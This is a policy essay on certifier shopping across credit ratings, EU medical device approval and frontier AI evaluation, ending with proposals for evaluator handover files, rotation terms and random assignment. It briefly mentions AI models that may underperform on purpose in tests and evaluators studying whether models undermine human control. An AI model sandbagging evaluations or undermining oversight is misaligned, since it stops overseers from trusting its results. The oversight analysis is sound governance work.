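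An issuer engages in rating shopping when it seeks ratings from several agencies and publishes only the best. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in 2009 that this can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but inflation had appeared only recently, which Skreta and Veldkamp attributed to securities becoming more complex. Agencies largely agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking another one. They disagree more about a security built from thousands of mortgages, and the issuer can then publish the most optimistic opinion.

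Suppose an issuer is selling a security worth $500 million. Each agency is equally likely to value it too high or too low by the same amount, and the agencies' errors are independent. For a simple bond the error is $1 million, and for a complex security it is $20 million. If the issuer publishes only the highest valuation, the average overstatement is:

| Agencies consulted | Chance that at least one is too high | Simple bond | Complex security |
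|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | 75% | $0.5m | $10m |
| 3 | 87.5% | $0.75m | $15m |

If each extra opinion costs $1 million, the issuer of the simple bond should stop at one, because a second would bring in only $0.5 million on average. The issuer of the complex security should consult all three agencies. Each agency's valuations are right on average, but investors see a biased selection of them.

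The issuer gains only if investors don't adjust for how the published rating was chosen. If they knew it was the highest of three, they could lower their price by $15 million. More competition would make the problem worse in this model, because each new agency gives the issuer another chance of a high rating.

### Shopping or catering

Moody's and S&P had long dominated the credit rating market when Fitch grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became worse at predicting default and less closely matched the interest rates that investors demanded.

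These results support the view that competition can lower standards, but shopping doesn't explain them well. Moody's and S&P rated most large American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer wanted them to, so an issuer could rarely hide a poor rating given by either agency. One of several possible explanations Becker and Milbourn offer is that a good reputation is worth less to an agency that has to share the market, so the agency has less reason to protect its reputation by being strict.

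Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) tested shopping more directly in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pool many debts and are sold in slices with different levels of risk. If issuers shopped, slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should default less often than slices with only one AAA rating, because the issuer of a slice with one rating may have hidden a worse opinion from the other agency. Instead, slices with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. They also found that an agency tended to raise its rating above what its own model supported when its competitor used more lenient assumptions.

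Griffin and colleagues call this catering: the agency changes its opinion to keep the business, so the issuer has no bad rating to hide. An AI evaluator who softens a report to avoid losing next year's contract is behaving similarly. Both studies agree that competition can make agencies more lenient, but Griffin and colleagues reject shopping as an explanation for the CDO market, while Becker and Milbourn leave the mechanism more open. Neither study refutes Skreta and Veldkamp for every market, since issuers could still have shopped for ratings on other complex securities, or dropped an agency after seeing its preliminary view.

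The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. Making issuers name every agency they consulted would expose shopping but would do little about catering, because there would be no unfavourable rating to disclose. Taking the choice of agency away from issuers would address both.

### The board that the Senate approved

By the time of the financial crisis, many mortgage-backed securities had ratings that were too high. In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of complex securities, almost a third of which had been rated AAA. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken to stop banks from "shopping around" for ratings, as HousingWire reported.

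The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) contains the text of the plan, which covered structured finance products (securities built from pools of loans). Issuers would no longer be allowed to ask an agency for a product's initial rating. They would apply to a new Credit Rating Agency Board, which would choose an agency from those it had approved for that type of security. The board could use a lottery, a rota or another method, but it couldn't consider the issuer's preference. Investor representatives would hold at least half the seats, and issuers, rating agencies and independent members would each have at least one.

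To reward accuracy, the board would also evaluate every agency at least once a year, comparing its ratings with how the securities performed and with other agencies' ratings. It could then give better agencies more work. An agency could refuse an assignment, but it would have to explain why in writing, and the SEC would publish the explanation. Agencies would set their own fees unless the board decided to regulate fees.

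Judging agencies by defaults on the securities they rated would have been slow. Suppose one in 1,000 of a careful agency's AAA securities defaults each year, and three in 1,000 of a lax agency's. If each has rated 200 such securities, the careful agency has an 82% chance of seeing no defaults in a year and the lax one has a 55% chance. The board would need many years, or a crisis, to tell them apart. It would therefore have had to rely on comparing agencies with one another and reviewing their methods, either of which could lead agencies to copy one another.

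An issuer could still buy more ratings once it had the assigned one. It would have to tell the public which agency the board had chosen, and passing off an extra rating as the assigned one would be illegal. In the example above, the issuer of the complex security could still advertise an inflated valuation, but investors would also have a valuation from an agency the issuer hadn't chosen.

### Why no board followed

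Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, was weaker than the Senate's plan. It required the SEC to study the idea for up to two years, then create an assignment system as it determined "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". If the SEC acted, it had to use the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But it could do nothing if it never decided that a system was needed.

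The study came out in December 2012, five months late. SEC staff had reviewed 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The staff compared an assignment system with a stronger version of an existing disclosure rule and with other ways of paying agencies. They recommended a roundtable discussion rather than any of these options, the law firm Orrick reported at the time. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) noted that some investors and rating services supported the proposal, while most participants in the securitization market opposed it.

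One objection in the study was that issuers would keep shopping for the extra ratings. This is true, but it matters less if investors rely on the assigned rating, which many might not have been able to do. The House Financial Services Committee cites a 2013 survey of bond funds in which 42% had guidelines calling for ratings from S&P, Moody's or a "major" agency. If the board had assigned a small agency, an issuer hoping to sell to those funds would have had to hire a large one as well.

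The market was also concentrated. Eight agencies could rate these securities in 2011, but the three largest had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings. A lottery with equal chances would have sent five-eighths of new work to agencies that had produced only 6% of the existing ratings, some of which had almost no experience rating these securities. If the board had weighted the lottery by capacity, the three largest would have kept most of the business. They would still have lost their reason to please issuers, but the plan's supporters also hoped to help new competitors.

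DBRS, a smaller agency with about 3% of the ratings, told the SEC that central assignment was "neither necessary nor appropriate". It objected that the plan would create an elite group of agencies that alone could give initial ratings. DBRS might have gained a lot of work from a lottery, so its opposition is harder to dismiss as self-interest than that of the dominant agencies.

Fees were another difficulty. The SEC asked whether agencies that were sure of a share of the work would charge too much, and whether they would refuse to take part if the board set fees too low. South Korea's experience suggests that the first concern was reasonable. The second was too, because rating agencies had just refused to cooperate with another part of Dodd-Frank, which exposed them to lawsuits over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. Several large agencies forbade issuers to quote their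 ratings. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings, so sales of new asset-backed securities temporarily stopped. The SEC then said it would not enforce the requirement.

The SEC held its roundtable in 2013. The House Financial Services Committee found that by July 2021 the SEC had taken no further action to reform the system in which issuers pay for their ratings. An advisory committee suggested changes in 2020, and the House committee's 2021 draft bill, the *Commercial Credit Rating Reform Act*, would have set up an assignment board for ordinary corporate bonds as well. Neither led to a board. South Korea's law set a schedule for designation, whereas Section 939F let a reluctant regulator postpone the decision indefinitely.

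### Inviting unpaid second opinions

The disclosure rule that the SEC staff considered strengthening, Rule 17g-5, has applied since June 2010. SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains that the hired agency must keep a password-protected list of the structured products it is rating. The issuer or another arranger of the sale must post on a website, at the same time, everything it gives the hired agency, so that any other registered agency can read it and issue an unsolicited rating.

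This could discourage lenient ratings. An issuer that picked a lenient agency would risk having a stricter one publish a lower rating, and an agency tempted to inflate a rating would know that its rivals could see the same data. But nobody has to pay for the second opinion, so an agency might spend weeks analysing a security for free and annoy a potential client. DFIN (2023), a company that sells the websites, adds that an agency that uses them more than a few times a year must rate at least 10% of the securities it looks up. This condition stops agencies from browsing rivals' deals out of curiosity, but it also makes occasional checks take more work.

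Few agencies seem to have taken up the invitation. In 2018 an industry group told the SEC that very few unhired agencies had asked its members for access. The group represented issuers that had to run the websites, so it had a reason to play down the rule's value. Still, the SEC was concerned enough to tell its staff to examine how well the rule worked. In *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Rule 17g-5 under the Exchange Act* (November 2025), the trade associations CREFC, MBA and SIFMA asked the SEC to remove the posting requirements. Ivey's *SEC Asked to Rescind Disclosures for Unsolicited Ratings* (2025) reports that they said the requirements had hurt the market for securities backed by commercial mortgages.

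In Gujarat, by contrast, the inspectors who rechecked the audits couldn't take the factory on as a client. A regulator could come closer to this arrangement by paying an agency to rate a random sample of securities.

### Rotation for a narrow class of securities

The EU chose rotation instead, but only for re-securitisations, which are securities built from other securitised debt. Under Regulation 462/2013, an agency can normally rate new re-securitisations backed by assets from the same originator for no more than four years. It must then wait as long as its contract lasted, up to four years, before rating more of them. The rule exempts small agencies, and it doesn't apply if at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of the outstanding re-securitisations.

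The European Commission first proposed rotation for a much wider range of ratings. Investors and issuers objected that there were too few experienced agencies to rotate between, which was also a problem for the American plan. The final rule covers only re-securitisations, which are among the most complex products, where Skreta and Veldkamp would expect the most shopping. But issuers still choose each new agency, just as companies choose each new auditor under audit rotation. Re-securitisations also became rare after the crisis, so the rule had little to regulate.

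The same regulation requires issuers of structured products to obtain ratings from at least two agencies. An issuer therefore can't publish just one flattering opinion, but it can still choose both agencies. Griffin and colleagues found that CDO slices with two AAA ratings defaulted more often than those with one, which is a reason to doubt that a second opinion adds much when the issuer picks who gives it.

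## Medical devices and AI in the EU: one application at a time

EU law forbids the maker of a medical device to apply to two certifiers at once, although it requires the issuer of a structured bond to get two credit ratings. A company that wants to sell a hip replacement in the EU applies to one notified body, a private organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products against EU law. If that body refuses, the company can try another but must tell it about the refusal. The EU's AI Act of 2024 copies part of this system for some AI products.

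### Who pays for the CE mark

A medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it complies with EU rules and lets the manufacturer sell it across the EU. For most of the simplest devices, the manufacturer declares compliance without outside review. For riskier ones, a notified body must first examine the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. The body can issue a certificate for up to five years, then renew it after a new assessment.

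*From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed hip implants, points out that the manufacturer commissions and pays the notified body and also compiles the evidence. The manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that is qualified for that type of device. A single lenient body can therefore let a bad implant into hospitals in every member country.

### A hip replacement that did not exist

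In 2012 reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented a metal-on-metal hip implant called the Changi and tried to get it approved. They modelled it on a hip that had come off the market in 2010 and wrote an application that showed many of its flaws. According to Mesh Medical Device News Desk, they took it to 14 notified bodies, and only four raised concerns. The reporters approached several bodies at once, although the law already prohibited this.

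Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* says the hip won provisional approval in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic, where one representative told the reporters that he was on the side of manufacturers, not patients. The Czech body's fee depended on whether the device passed. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a sales pitch in Seoul by a firm that called itself the "exclusive partner" of a Czech notified body. The firm all but guaranteed the hip access to the European market and said it had over 1,000 clients.

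The Changi had only provisional approval, not a certificate, and a full review might still have stopped it. Some of the bodies also disputed the story. Hungary investigated its own bodies and found that they had known about the risks and had not made the reporters an offer because there was too little data about the device, according to the Hungarian Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*. The reporters did show that a manufacturer could visit a dozen bodies, hear which was most eager for its business and apply there.

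British MPs called this "forum shopping". In the UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), the Science and Technology Committee asked for a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body. The notified bodies preferred to regulate themselves. In *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015), their association, Team-NB, pointed to a mandatory code of conduct, but the code bound only the bodies that signed it, and the most lenient ones had the least reason to sign.

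### The implant maker that never switched

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, kept the same notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, throughout its time under the EU system. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest court, the Cour de cassation. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a different silicone gel from the one in its approved documents. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants by the time the product came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

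PIP's purchase records gave strong grounds for suspicion. Its orders of the approved gel dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none, though it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. At 300 grams each, they would have needed six tonnes. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department, but TÜV argued in court that nobody could expect them to compare gel purchases with implant production unless they already suspected something. It said the comparison was complicated because PIP bought many materials for several kinds of implant and might have been using up old stock. But old stock could hardly explain a whole year without an order after two years of falling purchases.

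The judges called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. A German patient who sued TÜV said it had visited PIP only eight times between 1998 and 2008 and had always announced its visits, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. In her case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, but had to act when something suggested that a device might break the rules.

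TÜV Rheinland presents itself as a victim of the fraud, and its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* notes that three French criminal courts agreed. But a certifier can be both deceived and careless. In a second ruling on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the civil judges of the Cour de cassation faulted TÜV's French subsidiary because its auditors had played down the problems they found, recommended that PIP keep its certificate and grown steadily closer to the company.

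The French regulator had left the checking to TÜV, which did not send it its annual reports. The regulator inspected PIP in June 2001, found many discrepancies, accepted the company's answers and did not return until 2010, according to ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020). A surgeon's warnings, a denunciation and a rise in reported ruptures prompted the March 2010 inspection that exposed the fraud. ANSM doubts that even a surprise inspection would have uncovered such an elaborate fraud earlier, but it recommends more surprise inspections and wants inspectors to compare raw materials with finished products every time.

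Rules on voluntary switching could not have caught PIP, which never changed certifier, but mandatory rotation might have. Under a nine-year limit like Italy's for company auditors, a new body would have taken over in 2006, almost four years into the fraud. It could still have missed the gel, especially if it announced its visits as the first one did.

### Declaring refusals and withdrawals

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, let manufacturers keep choosing their notified body but added rules about what they must disclose. Under Article 53, a manufacturer may not apply to a second body for the same assessment while the first is still working on it. When it applies to another body, it must declare any application it withdrew before a decision and give information about any that was refused. If a manufacturer withdraws before a decision, the notified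 body must tell all the others about the withdrawal. Refused certificates go into a public database.

The ban on parallel applications would do little without these disclosures. If a manufacturer hid its refusals and asked three certifiers in turn, each with a 30% chance of missing a flaw, it would have the same 66% chance of a pass as the developer in the earlier example. If the second and third certifiers instead knew about the earlier refusals and looked harder, so that each had a 10% chance of missing the flaw, the chance of a pass would fall to 43% (1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9).

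The duty to declare withdrawn applications matters as much as the duty to declare refusals. A manufacturer can usually tell when an assessment is going badly, and if it only had to declare refusals, it could withdraw just before one and apply to another certifier with nothing to declare.

Article 53 covers only applications, and most of what the BMJ's reporters did came before that stage. A manufacturer can still meet several bodies, ask how much clinical evidence each would want, and apply only to the least demanding. The MPs' proposal to record every approach would have covered those meetings, but it would also have recorded many innocent questions about prices and waiting times.

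Article 58 covers manufacturers that switch bodies after getting a certificate. The manufacturer and the new body must sign an agreement, which the old body joins "where practicable". The agreement must set out when the old certificates expire, the last serial or batch number for which the old body is responsible, and how documents will be transferred. The article doesn't require anyone to give a reason for the change or list unresolved problems, whereas a ship's old classification society must report every overdue repair.

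Suppose a notified body finds that a factory's sterilisation records are unreliable and gives the manufacturer three months to fix them. If it suspends the certificate, the suspension appears in the public database, but if the manufacturer switches to another body before the three months are up, the new body may find nothing there. The new body can demand any information it needs, including the old audit reports, but it has to think to ask, and it may be reluctant to put an awkward question to a client it has just won.

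Other parts of the regulation make a lenient body less useful to a manufacturer. For certain high-risk devices, including new implants in the highest risk class, a notified body must consult a panel of experts about the clinical evidence. The manufacturer can choose its notified body but not the panel. The body can reject the panel's advice, but it has to justify this to the authorities, and the European Commission lists such cases every year. Renewed certificates and some modified versions of a manufacturer's existing devices are exempt from the consultation.

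National authorities also have to review samples of the notified bodies' clinical assessments, a form of back-check done on paper. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety ...* adds that a notified body may no longer sell a manufacturer advice about a device it is assessing. After PIP, notified bodies also had to make surprise visits to factories. These visits make it harder for a manufacturer to deceive its certifier, but they do less about a certifier that would rather not find problems, because the certifier itself carries them out.

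### Too few bodies to shop among

There appears to be no published study of whether Articles 53 and 58 have reduced shopping. A researcher could use the database of refusals to count how many refused devices a second body later approved, and to check whether some bodies approved far more of them than others. A small number of refusals would be hard to interpret, since manufacturers might be submitting better applications or withdrawing bad ones before a body refuses them.

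Any such study would also have to allow for a shortage of notified bodies that began before the new rules took effect. There were 75 under the old rules in 2013. Closer scrutiny after the fake hip cut the number to 58 over several years, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. All of them then needed a new designation under stricter requirements, and by February 2020 only 11 had one. *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* puts the number at 37 in January 2023. A 2025 Commission proposal, published by the Council of the European Union, gives the figure as 51.

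A manufacturer that has to wait a year for any notified body to take it on can't compare several. The shortage also makes it less costly for a certifier to be strict, because it can replace a lost client sooner. In the earlier model, losing a client worth $2 million a year cost the certifier $6 million. If the certifier can fill the gap in three months from a queue of other manufacturers, it loses only $0.5 million. With a 40% chance of losing the client, the expected cost of refusing drops from $2.4 million to $0.2 million.

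But this way of getting strict certifiers has drawbacks. Manufacturers paid more, and the study of dentistry predicted fewer products and higher prices as a result. A manufacturer with a good reason to leave a slow or incompetent body had few alternatives. The bottleneck also threatened supplies of critical devices, so the EU gave manufacturers more time to move to the new rules. Devices certified under the old system, which had also certified PIP, could therefore stay on sale for longer.

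### What the AI Act copied

The AI Act also lets a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, apply to "a notified body of their choice" (Annex VII, reproduced by Blue Note Logic). The provider must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with any other notified body. It makes the same declaration when it asks a body to approve its quality system (SpringLex, *Annex 7*).

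Under *Article 45* of the Act, a notified body must tell the others about every approval or certificate it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. It must also share relevant information about negative results with bodies that assess the same types of AI system. The overlap with the medical rules is only partial:

| Situation | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applying to two bodies at once | Banned | Provider must declare that it has not done so |
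| Earlier refusal | Manufacturer tells the new body, and the public can see it | Refusing body tells the other bodies |
| Application withdrawn before a decision | Manufacturer declares it, and the old body tells the others | No specific duty |
| Change of body after certification | Written agreement on dates and documents | No specific procedure |

The third row shows the most serious gap. An AI company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application, apply elsewhere and truthfully declare that no other body has the same application. The first body might have to warn others if its unfinished work counts as a negative result, but Article 45 doesn't specify when unfinished work counts as one. The gap is narrower for AI in medical devices because device makers follow the medical device procedure, which has its own rule on withdrawals.

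### Which AI systems need a notified body, and when

Most AI systems will never go to a notified body. The Act requires one for some "high-risk" systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarifies which. The first group is AI that is a product, or part of one, for which other EU law already requires an outside assessment, as with many medical devices. If that law lets manufacturers assess their own products by following official standards, they can still do so when they add AI, provided the standards they follow also cover the AI Act's requirements. The second group is biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, though some providers can also assess their own systems if they follow official standards. Companies that sell high-risk AI for hiring or marking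 exams assess it themselves.

The amendments also postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for biometric and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The amending regulation is clearly written for a system still short of notified bodies, though it doesn't say how many have been designated under the AI Act. It lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If one applied on the last day, officials would have about six months to approve it before the rules for products took effect. The EU had only 11 designated bodies 15 months before its new medical device rules applied,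 so a second shortage is quite possible. AI companies would then have little chance to shop for a lenient body, and governments would come under pressure to postpone the rules again.

For some AI systems, the company seems to have no choice of assessor. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for it. A frontier developer that built its own face-recognition product would therefore probably have a public assessor it hadn't chosen.

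### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The general-purpose models themselves, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, don't need a notified body. The AI Act puts separate duties on their developers, who can sign a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet those duties. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for independent external evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff.

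The developer selects these evaluators. The Code sets criteria for them, including expertise in the risk concerned and good information security. But unlike notified bodies, or IVOs as they would be under the FRONTIER Act, they don't need a license from any authority. A developer can go without them if it shows that the model is similar to one already established as safe, or if it has searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but it also rewards a developer for not searching hard.

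The Code has no equivalent of the single application. A developer can approach five evaluators and hire one, or replace a strict evaluator before the next model, and the new evaluator has no right to information from the old one. The main protection is a report that the developer must send to the AI Office. The report must explain why the developer chose its evaluators, or why it had none, and include their available reports as far as confidentiality allows. The developer would find it hard to leave out a critical report from an evaluator that had tested the model, but an evaluator it rejected after a first conversation would have written no report.

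The Code is also voluntary. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could still ask a developer why it had dropped last year's evaluator, but it would first have to notice the change by comparing the names in two reports.

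## Applying the remedies to a few AI developers and fewer auditors

The remedies for certifier shopping that helped with ships, accounts and factories relied on conditions that frontier AI may not share. Their success depends on how many certifiers a client can choose from, whether someone else can repeat the check, how quickly things change, and whether the client can leave the system.

| Case | Certifiers available | Can someone repeat the check? | Speed of change | Can the client leave? |
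|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Over 50, though IACS members dominate | Yes, with access to the tanks | Years | Yes, to a society outside the scheme |
| Large companies' accounts | Mainly the Big Four | Partly, often years later | About a year | Only by giving up its listing |
| Gujarat factories | Many small firms | Yes, within weeks | Days | Some simply file no audit |
| Complex bonds | Three large agencies and a few small ones | Only by waiting for defaults | Slow until a crisis | Yes, but with fewer buyers |
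| Medical devices | About 50 notified bodies | Partly | Years | Only by giving up the EU market |
| Frontier AI | A few specialists and many general consultancies | Test scores yes, judgements of risk no | Weeks or months | Yes, while schemes are voluntary |

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. General consultancies are also entering the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio. A developer that wanted to leave a strict specialist would find few others with the same skills, but a loose licensing rule would let it choose from many more firms.

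Back-checks worked in Gujarat because inspectors took many readings that others could repeat. Six AI developers reporting twice a year would produce only 12 verdicts, too few to tell a lenient evaluator from an unlucky one. But if each report contained 50 repeatable test results, there would be 600 a year, and rechecking one in five would give 120 comparisons. For these rechecks, each developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues report that some models have changed during an evaluation, invalidating the earlier results.

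They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want certificates to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This is sensible, but each lapse gives the developer a chance to look for a more lenient certifier, unless the original certifier has to do the renewal.

Leaving is easiest under the White House accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the six companies' pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive no report for a year and still keep its promise.

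### What an AI handover file should contain

A ship's old classification society passes on a list of overdue repairs. An AI evaluator would also need to pass on what the developer had refused to show it. A handover file for a developer changing evaluator in March might look like this, with invented examples:

| Entry | What the old evaluator records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open findings | Each unresolved problem, how serious it is and when the fix is due | Monitoring misses a fifth of internal use; fix due 30 April |
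| Unfinished inquiries | Suspicions it was still investigating and the evidence it needed | Model may be underperforming on purpose in biology tests |
| Access refused | What it asked for, when, and the developer's reason for refusing | Training logs, refused as a trade secret |
| Disputed redactions | What the developer removed over its objections, and whether its conclusions depend on it | Two passages on safeguards, one of them essential |
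| Reason for leaving | Separate signed statements from both sides | Developer cites cost; evaluator cites a dispute over scope |

The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer dismiss an evaluator who suspects a problem but has not yet made a finding. The entry for unfinished inquiries would help close that gap.

A record of refused access would help settle disputes over how much an evaluator could see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors are already expected to do under accounting standards. The record would also let the next evaluator ask for the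 same material on its first day.

METR's reports show that an evaluator can describe redactions without revealing what was redacted. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could also say whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A successor evaluator with those answers could avoid spending weeks asking for them again.

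But the old evaluator may have nothing to hand over. Anthropic (2026) proposes in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that evaluators not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, and the July FRONTIER Act lets developers impose similar limits. The evaluator could instead write the file inside the developer's secure systems and update it during the work. A government agency should hold a sealed copy so that the developer can't edit it later. The public notice could give only the names of both evaluators, the date, who ended the contract and how many serious findings remain open, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker.

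A new evaluator should have to refuse the job if the developer withholds the file or forbids the old evaluator to answer questions. It should also have to refuse if the developer still denies access that the old evaluator needed to reach a conclusion, because it would face the same obstacle. A milder rule would do when the repair of a serious finding is overdue. The new evaluator could start work but could not issue a favourable opinion until the old evaluator, or another chosen by the agency, had confirmed the repair. A developer that thinks the finding was wrong should be able to take the dispute to an independent arbiter.

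Disputes over fees or wording shouldn't block a change of evaluator. A developer must not avoid assessment because an evaluator refuses to take it on. If every available evaluator has to refuse a developer, the agency should appoint one and order the developer to provide the missing file or access.

### How long an evaluator should stay

Under both the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework, evaluators would have a new assessment or risk report to work on every six months. They also need time to learn how a developer works. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months inside OpenAI to study whether its models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to spend six weeks reviewing one subject, OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

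METR took only one month to assess risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise earlier, during training and internal use. To find those dangers, an evaluator has to understand the company's procedures as well as its models.

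Suppose a new evaluator needs four months to learn a developer's systems:

| Maximum term | Six-monthly reports | Share of the term spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 33% |
| 2 years | 4 | 17% |
| 3 years | 6 | 11% |
| 5 years | 10 | 7% |

Under a one-year limit, half the reports would come from an evaluator with only two months of informed work. A five-year limit would waste much less time, but some of what the evaluator learned would be out of date long before the end. Knowledge of a particular model may be useless after a year, while knowledge of who approves a release and where the company keeps its logs lasts longer. A limit of two or three years therefore seems more suitable than the nine or ten that Italy and the EU allow company auditors.

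The next evaluator could also join for the last six months of the current evaluator's term. With six developers and three-year terms, an average of one developer would have two evaluators at any time (6 × 6 ÷ 36 = 1). If each evaluation took a team the size of Apollo's, this overlap would require six more people across the field.

Rotating evaluators helps less when there are only a few, as with the Big Four audit firms, and the developer still picks each replacement. The Institute for Security and Technology calls for independent selection as well as rotation.

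### A lottery with only one possible result

Suppose an agency has to assign six developers, A to F, to four auditors, and each auditor has enough staff for two developers. There are 1,440 ways to do it. In 360 of them, three auditors take two developers each and the fourth takes none. In the other 1,080, two auditors take two developers each and the other two take one each.

Suppose senior staff at auditor 2 own shares in A and B, and auditor 3 sells consulting services to A, B, C and D. Removing those six conflicted pairs cuts the number of possible allocations to 130. Suppose auditor 4 then wins a government contract that leaves it with no staff to spare.

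| Developers | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 | Auditor 3 | Auditor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Eligible | Conflict | Conflict | Full |
| C and D | Eligible | Eligible | Conflict | Full |
| E and F | Eligible | Eligible | Eligible | Full |

A and B must now go to auditor 1, which fills both its places. That leaves only auditor 2 for C and D, and only auditor 3 for E and F. Any lottery the agency holds therefore has only one possible result, even though three-quarters of the original pairs were free of conflicts. If auditor 4 could take just one developer, there would be 27 possible allocations.

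A developer could also exploit the conflict rules. When auditor 4 still had room, A could have hired auditor 1 as a consultant, which would have disqualified auditor 1 and guaranteed A auditor 4. Once auditor 4 was full, hiring auditor 1 would have left A with no eligible auditor. The law should therefore ban developers from buying other services from any auditor in the pool, with a waiting period for past contracts.

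Even if the agency could assign only auditor 1 to A, assignment would still be useful, because A couldn't dismiss the auditor for a harsh report. But A would know which auditor was coming and could try to win its favour in advance. The agency would also find it hard to suspend auditor 1, since A and B would then have no auditor.

Existing evaluators also have conflicts of interest. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. If agencies applied such a rule strictly, they might exclude some of the few people who can do the work. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from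 holding direct shares in the company but letting people who recently worked there serve as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for assessors, though the company also chose those assessors.

The example also treats auditors as interchangeable, but one may know about biology and another about deception. An agency could assign a lead auditor and let it bring in specialists. But if only one biology specialist were available, all six developers would depend on that specialist.

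### Anthropic's plan to rate and assign evaluators

Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" in its June framework. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The government or a common industry fund could pay evaluators, instead of the developer they assess. These measures are optional. The framework's basic duty requires each large developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which the developer chooses unless the agency steps in.

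Either way, the framework would also protect against poor evaluations. An agency could act if an evaluator was unqualified, had an interest in the result, or lacked the time or access to do a proper job. Possible penalties include fines and a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem. If the agency noticed, a developer would gain little by negotiating a narrow scope.

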